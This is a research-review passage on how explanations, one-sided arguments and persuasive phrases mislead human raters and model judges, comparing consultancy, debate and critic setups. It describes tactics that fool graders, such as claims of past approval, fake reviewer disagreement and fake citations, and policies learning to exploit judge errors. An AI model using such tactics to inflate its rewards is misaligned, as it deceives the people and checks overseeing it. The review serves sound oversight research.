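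Every participant in the first of these experiments saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against the answer.

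Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, these two numbers determine the false positive rate:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For people who saw only the answer, this is 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or 53%. The same calculation for each group gives:

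| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Precision | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Argument that it was right | 75% | 56% | 58% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 59% | 47% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 55% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 58% | 55% |

(The paper also gives the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by at most slightly more than one point.) A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. With arguments on both sides, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation.

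The differences are suggestive at best, because each group made only 100 judgements of wrong answers. With 100 independent judgements, a rate near 50% is typically off by 5 points, and the difference between two such rates by 7. The rise from 53% to 58% could easily be chance, and even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments is only about one and a half times the typical error. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person supplied four of the judgements.

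The paper's main conclusion, that explanations create false trust, also conflicts with its own measure. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answers would accept 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones, so nearly half of what they accepted would be wrong. People who also saw a one-sided argument would accept 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones, which is more wrong answers but a slightly smaller share of those accepted. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure in the group without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limitation.

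For training, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers matters most, because it determines how much more reward right answers earn. The gap was only 8 points with no explanation, 17 with a one-sided argument, and 21 with either the full reasoning or arguments on both sides. A developer who could fix the format of every answer would do well to require both sides. But in ordinary RLHF the policy's style can change. People accepted answers with a one-sided argument more often than answers with a two-sided one, both when the answer was right (75% against 68%) and when it was wrong (58% against 47%). If those differences are real, training for approval would move the policy away from two-sided arguments, the format in which people accepted the fewest wrong answers.

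Asking people whether an explanation helped them would not fix this. In 83% of cases, participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer, a higher share than for any other kind of explanation, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer was given. Participants who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, while those who didn't accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

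### When an explanation exposes the error

In some tasks explanations do help people catch mistakes. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 science and engineering students ten logical-reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the ten correctly. Groups of 20 students saw its answer alone or with some further help:

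| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students counted as recovering only if they rejected the model's wrong answer and picked the right option. With the model's explanation, 47.5% recovered, so at most 52.5% accepted the wrong answer, and fewer did if some students chose a different wrong option. Students who read the model's explanations were also the only group to score above the model's own 60%. Those who saw only its answers would have scored higher by always agreeing with it.

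The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a grid. Students who read a model's explanation agreed with 84% of its right answers but recovered from only 16% of its wrong ones. That was the lowest recovery rate for any kind of help, although with 20 students per group the differences could be due to chance. In a smaller study, 27 students solved such puzzles in stages. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Reading the explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate, at 49%.

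Explanations helped with the LSAT and not elsewhere, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the explanation and the problem are in the same form. An LSAT question is a short text containing everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text, and a bad step may stand out. With the visual puzzles, the reader has to turn words back into shapes. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, explanations probably didn't help because participants lacked the necessary knowledge, since the researchers deliberately chose people who could not check the physics. But the studies also used different models, explanations and participants, and no experiment has varied only how easy an explanation is to check.

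If checkability is the cause, overreliance should be worst on tasks beyond the rater's own ability. Developers also most want explanations for these tasks, because a rater who could solve the problem would hardly need one.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

Giving people more time, a chance to question the model, or access to outside sources might solve this. In an encouraging early result, Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to find out why.

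On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. Recchia and colleagues infer that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. The pattern is consistent with this, but people may also have asked more about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in Bowman and colleagues' other task, which used questions about long stories that nobody had time to read in full.

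The rule can produce high scores without the person really checking the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 60 right, including 20 of those 30. The person answers the 30 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 40 are right, so together they score 70, 10 more than the model alone. This advantage disappears as the model improves. If a better model gets 80 right, including all 30 that the person knows, together they score 80, the same as the model alone. In both cases, the person catches no mistakes on questions they couldn't already answer.

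Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a pilot experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked before answering. They got 69% of the questions right, compared with 75% for the model when asked directly, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

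*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, describes how people caught some of the errors. Each participant had one question that the model initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Such checking worked in only about a fifth of the cases where it was needed, and a model that gave consistent false answers would have been harder to catch.

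Half the participants in the pilot also read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side. This group scored 73%, no better than the model alone, but did better than the other participants when the model's first answer was wrong. The result agrees with Palod and colleagues' experiment. Two-sided arguments made people trust the model less. This helps when the model is wrong, but it made people's stated probabilities less accurate overall because the model was usually right.

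### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions in their main experiment. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks, and paid most of them at least $840. For each question, participants stated how likely each option was, read an answer from GPT-4, and revised their estimate. Then they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

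GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After their research, participants were right on 74% without the guiding questions and 73% with them. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer when they read it, and on average their confidence rose again after their research. The second increase was smaller than on the questions GPT-4 got right, so the research had some value. But it raised confidence in wrong answers even among later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

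Participants' notes suggest that many treated the absence of any contradiction as support for the model's answer. One wrote that the "AI answer aligned with my research" about a question the model had got wrong. The guiding questions were of limited help. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. But some rise in confidence could be reasonable, since a search that finds nothing against an answer is weak evidence for it. Whether the rise shows bias depends on how a careful person's confidence should change on average when the answer is wrong.

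Suppose that research contradicts 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. An empty search should multiply the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36. A contradiction should multiply them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth. On wrong answers, 70% of searches come up empty and 30% find a contradiction, so the average change in log-odds is

0.70 × ln(1.36) + 0.30 × ln(1/6) = 0.22 − 0.54 = −0.32

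The average is also negative for any other pair of unequal percentages, provided the person knows how informative a search is. Recchia and colleagues found that average log-odds went up on wrong answers. Participants must therefore have read too much into what they found, unless the online evidence for the 12 questions happened to be unusually misleading.

It is less certain that seeing the model's answer caused the error, since people might have misread the same legal websites without it. The longer paper describes a small comparison group of ten people who did the same research without AI. They scored 73% on average, about the same as everyone else, but their individual scores were far more spread out. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle anything, but the difference in spread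 would make sense if seeing the answer pulled everyone towards the model's own score.

If it did, raters would share these errors, and averaging couldn't remove them. Raters in RLHF always see the model's answer before they judge it.

### What the experiments leave open about model judges

No model judge did the participants' task in these studies, so they can't show whether one would make the same errors. Models appeared only in other roles. The GPT-4o fact-checker in the political experiments rated claims one at a time, with web search. It might do much worse judging a whole conversation containing 22 claims, and its accuracy as a fact-checker is no evidence of whether a long list of claims would sway it.

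The trivia questions used by Steyvers and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They measured the confidence of a small version of GPT-4o by showing it its own answer and asking whether it was true. The model's probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for people. But only the people had read an explanation, so the comparison doesn't show whether the explanation would have misled the model. Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that found confirmation bias in language models, and they advise anyone who uses models as judges to test for it.

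A model judge might also reject more wrong answers because it has more knowledge. If Palod and colleagues had used a judge that could solve the exam problems, it would have rejected most of the wrong answers however persuasive the explanations were. That would be useful to a developer, but it would not show that the judge could resist persuasion on problems it couldn't solve. To test this separately, a researcher would have to show people and a model judge the same wrong answers with and without the explanation, and compare the changes in their false positive rates. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people's rate rose from 53% to 58% with the explanation. A judge whose rate rose from 10% to 15% would be much more accurate than they were but, by this measure, just as easily persuaded.

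The human half of such a test would have to be much larger than existing experiments. A researcher would need nearly 1,600 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points from around 50%. That is about 16 times as many as Palod and colleagues had. At Lambert's prices for preference labels, the human judgements for two groups would cost a little over $3,000, and the model's would cost about $30 at most.

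## Persuasive arguments for wrong answers: where model judges also fail

Model judges, like people, accept more wrong answers when someone argues for those answers. Researchers have found this with reading questions, medical claims, mathematics and pictures. In a few of the experiments, people judged the same material, so we can check whether arguments mislead people and models equally often and whether the same arguments mislead both.

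### Consultancy and debate

Suppose a judge must choose between two explanations of why a pilot abandons a rescue in a science-fiction story the judge hasn't read. Answer A is that the ship was short of fuel. Answer B, the correct one, is that the pilot had found out the distress call was fake.

In consultancy, one adviser who has read the story argues for a single answer, and the judge can ask questions before choosing. The experimenter assigns the answer. Half the time it is A, the wrong one, and the adviser must make the best case for it, perhaps by quoting a line about a falling fuel gauge. In debate, two advisers who have read the story argue for opposing answers, so the adviser for B can point out that the pilot refuels two pages later. Consultancy is closer to ordinary RLHF, where the rater sees only the output of the model that wrote the answer.

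Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran both tests on questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of the time, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts well. They collected 953 judgements from these 21 in the final test.

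| What the judge had to go on | People's accuracy | Model judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People did better than the model in every row, but they were already 12 points ahead before anyone argued. Debate added 28 points for both, while consultancy added 18 for people and only 6 for the model. The model's 54% with consultancy was barely above the 50% it would have scored by always agreeing with the consultant or by guessing. People also did badly when the consultant was wrong, though not as badly as the model. The final test had only 47 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

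Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by best-of-N selection, with a model choosing the most convincing version of each argument. More persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models start out bad at defending false answers because their training discourages it, so selection helps a consultant's false case more than a true one. In a debate, the false case faces an opponent who has improved just as much and whose answer the story supports. The judge in these trials was GPT-4-Turbo, so this was an early demonstration that selecting for persuasion can make a model rater less accurate.

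Taking the majority of several verdicts raised the model judge's accuracy by 4 points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy, as one would expect if a lone adviser causes systematic errors.

### The same claims before people and models

The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the judges had trustworthy quotations to rely on. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a subject about which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half sceptical, to judge 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o acted as the advisers. Participants judged each claim before and after the arguments, in 448 sessions of each format, and the researchers then gave the same claims and arguments to model judges.

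After debate, people were 70.1% accurate, GPT-4o 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 70.7%. After consultancy, people scored 60.0%, slightly below the 61.4% they scored with no arguments, and Qwen scored about 52%. GPT-4o did best in debate, at up to 78.5%, when its instructions described one of the participants and that person's beliefs. Because it was then about 8 points more accurate than the people it was imitating, it can't have been reproducing all their mistakes.

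The overall figure for consultancy hides large movements in both directions. From the session counts that Rahman and colleagues publish, one can work out how often people sided with the consultant's answer:

| Consultant's answer | Agreed before hearing the consultant | Agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong | 39.1% | 62.6% |

The consultant gained 22 points when arguing for the right answer and 23.5 when arguing for the wrong one. Only 49% of people who began with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued for the wrong one.

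*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. It covered little-known scientific topics such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the 507 participants started with a false general belief about their topic.

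| Judge | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (small open model) | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than its results support. GPT-5.2 improved in debate, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. People improved the most, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy of 57.6% came from only about 90 people, too few to show that they did better than guessing. The consultancy results are clearer. A single adviser did not help people and made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

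### Phrases that raise a grade

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether adding one persuasive sentence to a wrong solution raises the score a model judge gives it. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics tests, and asked 14 model judges to score them from 0 to 5, with and without the added sentence. They used seven kinds of sentence, all unrelated to the mathematics. One kind was a claim that an expert had checked the solution, and another was a claim that most people agreed with it.

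All 14 judges gave some wrong solutions higher scores when persuasive phrases were added. The strongest effect came from a statement that the judge had approved such reasoning in the past. Counting only the cases where it worked, it raised scores by 3.6% on average. Appeals to pity usually failed. Larger models were not clearly safer. The statement about past approval raised the scores given by Qwen 2.5 72B more than those given by the 14B version on all six tests.

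These effects are small compared with the judges' ordinary leniency. The biggest rise in the main results, 8%, took GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score for wrong competition solutions from 3.88 to 4.19. Qwen 2.5 72B gave wrong solutions to another set of problems 3.48 out of 5 without any persuasive language. Partial credit might justify some of that score, but for a developer using these scores as rewards, the 3.48 is a bigger concern than the tenth of a point that a persuasive phrase adds. A model trained on these rewards could still learn to add the phrase, since that is easier than fixing the mathematics.

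No people graded these solutions. A person who reads "you have supported this reasoning before" may remember that they haven't, but a model judge usually has no record of its earlier verdicts to check.

### A lower bar or a blurred view

A judge that accepts more wrong answers may have become more lenient or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 judges that can read images 180 questions about medical scans, charts and other pictures. Each question came with one proposed answer, wrong in 96 cases and right in 84, and the researchers changed only the explanation attached to it.

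Their method, signal detection theory, comes from psychology. Imagine that every answer makes some impression of correctness on the judge, and that right answers make a stronger impression on average. The judge accepts whatever clears a certain bar. Two numbers describe such a judge:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

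The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The first number, d′, is the distance between right and wrong answers as the judge perceives them, and is 0 for a judge that can't tell them apart. The second, c, is the height of the bar, and is negative for a lenient judge. Applying the formulas to the average rejection rates of the 14 judges gives:

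| Explanation attached | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

The explanations lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer but left them about as able as before to tell right from wrong. When Cai and colleagues calculated c and d′ for each judge, the drop in c was statistically significant, but the change in d′ was not. The results would look the same if the explanations instead made every answer seem better by the same amount, and the judges would give the same verdicts.

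The people in Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions changed in the same way. If we count agreement with the consultant as acceptance, their d′ went from 0.58 to 0.67 and their c from −0.01 to −0.66. The tasks were too different to compare the sizes of the changes, since a three-round conversation should move a judge further than a paragraph does. But in both experiments, a one-sided case made the judge more willing to accept the answer, whether or not it was right.

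Explanations lowered the judges' overall accuracy by less than 2 points in Cai and colleagues' experiment, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Explanations would still inflate a model's score in an automated evaluation. If half of a model's answers are right, these judges would accept 67% of all its answers without explanations and 79% with ordinary ones, so a developer could record a 12-point improvement in a model that had only learned to explain its answers.

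Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques in the explanations, and the more rhetorical ones worked no better than the plainer ones. But the explanation had to support the answer. Vague filler made the judges slightly stricter, and reasoning taken from another question made them much stricter.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time themselves, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. So the weakness is not just ignorance, which could not have been established by testing hard questions alone. Telling the judges to be conservative, or to solve the question first, helped on average, but the results varied widely. Telling them to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate for wrong answers by 23 points and lowered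 another's by 1.

### Do stronger judges resist?

Two of the 14 judges, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini hardly reacted to what the explanations contained, while Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Luna accepted more wrong answers when Cai and colleagues used a different set of pictures, so its resistance may depend on the task.

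Some judges can use an argument as evidence against the answer it defends. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the reasoning that Qwen3-8B had written before answering 500 factual questions, of which it got only 23% right. Their results, converted into shares of the right and wrong answers, are:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the reasoning | Right answers accepted, without and with the reasoning |
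|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The weak judge became more lenient, as people do with a consultant. The strong judges found mistakes in the reasoning and became stricter, but Claude then also rejected nearly half of the right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, however, every judge became more lenient, probably because a better writer's mistakes are harder to see. A policy also becomes a better writer during training, so a judge that resists its arguments at the start may not resist them at the end.

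Current frontier models also change their verdicts when someone argues back. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with up to ten turns of objections to their verdicts. The models were judging borderline cases, such as whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. A single invented claim that three independent reviewers disagreed changed about 27% of verdicts. A second model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies had changed about half by the tenth turn. Averaged over all types of pressure, Grok-4.1 with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%.

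Where gold labels existed, 70% of the verdict changes under the adaptive persuader went from right to wrong. The persuader always attacked the judge's first verdict, so a judge that was usually right mostly heard arguments for wrong answers. The figure therefore doesn't show that false arguments convinced the judges more easily than true ones. The study had no human comparison group. Most model judges give one verdict and never hear a reply, so for now the result applies mainly to uses such as appeals against automated moderation.

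Adding a critic helps some judges but not all. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution to a weaker judge, which made the judge more likely to accept the solution, whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers added a critic that was free to agree or disagree, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points in three of five pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of the improvement came from a single message by the critic.

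In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and its presence seems to have made the judge do less checking of its own. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. Without a critic, the judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them, depending on the format. With a critic, it had done so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the two sides' arguments.

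Unlike these experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a policy against the judge, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. With only the judge's verdicts as reward, the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. Training the policy against a critic prevented this and made it more accurate, although an unconstrained critic can also learn to exploit the judge.

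### Position, length and other habits

Model judges also make errors unrelated to the quality of an argument. Khan and colleagues found that their judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo occasionally did so while remaining more than 98% confident. The judges also preferred longer arguments, even when they were weaker, and sometimes relied on quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

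People share some of these weaknesses. The order of the answers affected GPT-4-Turbo about as much as it affected people, and people were more sensitive to it than GPT-4-Turbo when they had no arguments to read. It affected GPT-3.5 far more than either. The people in Steyvers and colleagues' study trusted longer explanations more, so a preference for length isn't unique to models either. The clearest difference was in confidence. After a debate, people were underconfident in their verdicts, while the model judge was overconfident. But Rahman and colleagues' participants were also overconfident, so this difference may depend on the people and the subject.

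The newest models rarely change their verdicts for mechanical reasons. *Jagged Judges* measured how often a verdict changed when the researchers repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or reversed the order of two arguments. On average, each of the nine judges changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest, at 2%, but sustained pressure changed 44% of its verdicts. Asking a judge the same question many times, as Banerjee and colleagues did, therefore doesn't test whether someone could persuade it to change its answer.

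Crude manipulation can backfire. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared large judges with small models built only to make decisions. Inserting a fake note from an evaluator into an answer raised the accuracy of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, from 75% to 88%, apparently because the judge counted the note against the answer that contained it. Fake citations were more successful, changing 18% to 28% of the verdicts of several of the small models, and the large judges were no more robust.

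### Equal failure rates, different failures

After debate, the people in Rahman and colleagues' study were wrong about 30% of the time, and so was GPT-4o. The two may have been wrong about different claims, so their matching error rates don't show that GPT-4o can stand in for people in a study of persuasion.

The study also reports how often GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person who had judged the same claim with the same arguments. After debate, this was 67.9%. On a true-or-false claim, the two agree only if both are right or both are wrong. If x is the share of sessions in which both were wrong, then both were right in 1 − 0.299 − 0.302 + x of them, and

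0.399 + 2x = 0.679

so x is 0.14. (This assumes that the reported accuracies and the agreement rate cover the same sessions.) GPT-4o was thus wrong in 0.14/0.299, or 47%, of the sessions in which the person was wrong. If their errors had been unrelated the figure would have been 30%, so some claims or debates did mislead both. Still, more than half of the people's errors were ones that GPT-4o did not make.

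After consultancy, the overlap almost disappeared, with people and GPT-4o agreeing on only 52.2% of claims. If both had always believed the consultant, they would have agreed every time. People were right 60% of the time, so a judge with an accuracy between 50% and 70%, and errors unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on 50% to 54% of claims. One-sided arguments misled people and are known to mislead models, but in this experiment an argument that persuaded a person was hardly more likely than any other to persuade GPT-4o.

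Model judges also differ from one another in which persuasion techniques sway them. Cai and colleagues ranked the 41 techniques by how much each affected each judge, and the rankings agreed only weakly, at about 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The fact that a phrase sways one judge is therefore weak evidence that it will sway another model, and weaker evidence that it will sway a person.

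Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured persuasion in hard legal disputes, which have no gold label. They had stronger and weaker models argue each side of 15 cases on which appeal judges had disagreed, then measured how much a model judge's decision depended on which model had written the arguments. Giving the same arguments to people would show whether a skilled advocate can sway human judges, model judges or both in each case.

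For a developer, how often GPT-4o shares human raters' errors matters more than its overall error rate. If a company used GPT-4o to find the debated COVID-19 claims that its human raters had got wrong, GPT-4o would give the right verdict on 53% of them and could flag those errors. It would confirm the raters' mistake on the other 47%.

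## Emotional appeal and confident wording: people and models compared

In the COVID-19 debates, people and GPT-4o were given the same arguments but often misjudged different claims. The results don't show which features of an argument swayed one and not the other. To find out, other researchers have given people and models the same forum replies, legal papers or quiz answers and compared how they respond to emotion, credentials and confident wording. In some of these studies, people respond more to emotion. But the gap depends heavily on which people took part and what they had to decide, and in one case wording affected the models but not the people.

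### What changed a poster's mind

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their view give a delta, the Greek letter, to the reply that persuaded them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these deltas as a record of what persuades people. They built 3,016 pairs, each made up of two replies to the same post, one that had earned a delta directly and one that had not. Eight models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5, then read each post with one reply at a time and judged, in the role of the poster, whether the reply had changed their mind.

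Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the matches that luck would produce:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies in this collection had worked, so chance agreement is 50% regardless of how often a model labels replies as successful. For example, a model that labeled a random 80% of replies as successful would match the posters on 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of them. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These values correspond to agreement on 54% to 59% of the replies, so the best model was nine percentage points above chance.

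The models made similar numbers of mistakes but leaned in opposite directions. The published error rates give the following figures for three of them, with d′ measuring how well a model separates the two kinds of reply and c how strict it is:

| Model and role | Yes to replies that persuaded the poster | Yes to replies that did not | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as poster | 38% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.46 |
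| MiniMax-M2.5 as poster | 57% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as poster | 84% | 75% | 0.31 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as observer | 24% | 17% | 0.23 | 0.83 |

As posters, the three models were about equally bad at telling the replies apart. They differed almost entirely in how readily they said yes.

The models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 (GLM-4.7 and Gemini) to 0.55. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models share a way of judging that people don't. But a delta records one person's reaction, shaped by beliefs and experiences that the post may not mention, so a stranger reading the same exchange might not do better than 59% either. The study didn't recruit people to test this, so it can't separate the difference between models and people from the difference between a poster and everyone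 else.

Forum posters are also a poor match for paid raters, because they hold the opinion being challenged and asked to hear the other side. As in the political experiments, changing one's mind is not necessarily an error, so where models and posters disagree, the data can't show which judged better.

### Emotion, credentials and assertive words

To find out which replies people and models judged differently, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each reply for the three classical modes of persuasion: logic, emotion (including fear, sympathy and moral concern), and credibility (personal experience, expertise or a cited authority). Many replies used more than one. The table lists the combinations for which the paper reports both success rates. The reply counts are approximate, calculated from each combination's share of the collection.

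| Appeals in the reply | Replies | Persuaded the poster | Persuaded the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 60 | 42% | 24% |
| Credibility only | 13 | 31% | 30% |
| Emotion and credibility | 90 | 43% | 49% |
| Logic, emotion and credibility | 920 | 57% | 66% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models give emotional appeals too little weight and credibility too much. The claim about emotional appeals rests on about 60 replies, 25 of which persuaded the poster. A rate from so few replies is typically off by 6 points, so the 17-point gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The claim about credibility has more data behind it. Emotional replies that also offered credentials did twice as well with the models as those that didn't, but hardly any better with people. But some of the models' acceptance of these replies may reflect general leniency, since the figures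 imply that they also accepted purely logical replies slightly more often than the posters did.

Other evidence confirms that credentials sway model judges, but doesn't show that only models are swayed. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached labels to answers saying who had written them. The judges preferred answers labelled as human to those labelled as a model's, and preferred both to answers of unknown origin. When some answers were labelled "expert", the judges preferred those most. When one answer was labelled "human" and the other "unknown", swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 7 points on explanations and 14 on creative writing. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges.

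Assertive wording had the opposite pattern in the forum data, with assertive replies doing slightly better with people and no better with models. Chen and colleagues counted words such as "certainly", "nothing" and "anyone", and calculated how the odds of success changed as a reply contained more of them. For people the odds rose by a factor of 1.07, enough to lift a 50% chance to just under 52%. For models the factor was 1.01, which could easily be chance. However, the study did not directly test whether the two factors differ, and going by the reported significance levels, the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

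People and models differed more clearly on other features of the replies. Posters were more often persuaded by replies whose vocabulary differed from that of their own post, while models preferred replies with similar vocabulary. Replies that used "we" and "our" did worse with models, but the wording made no clear difference to people. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both.

The paper also reports that models react more strongly than people to features of the original post, such as its length, but those comparisons mean little because every post contributes as many successful replies as failed ones. Long and short posts therefore have the same success rate among people by design.

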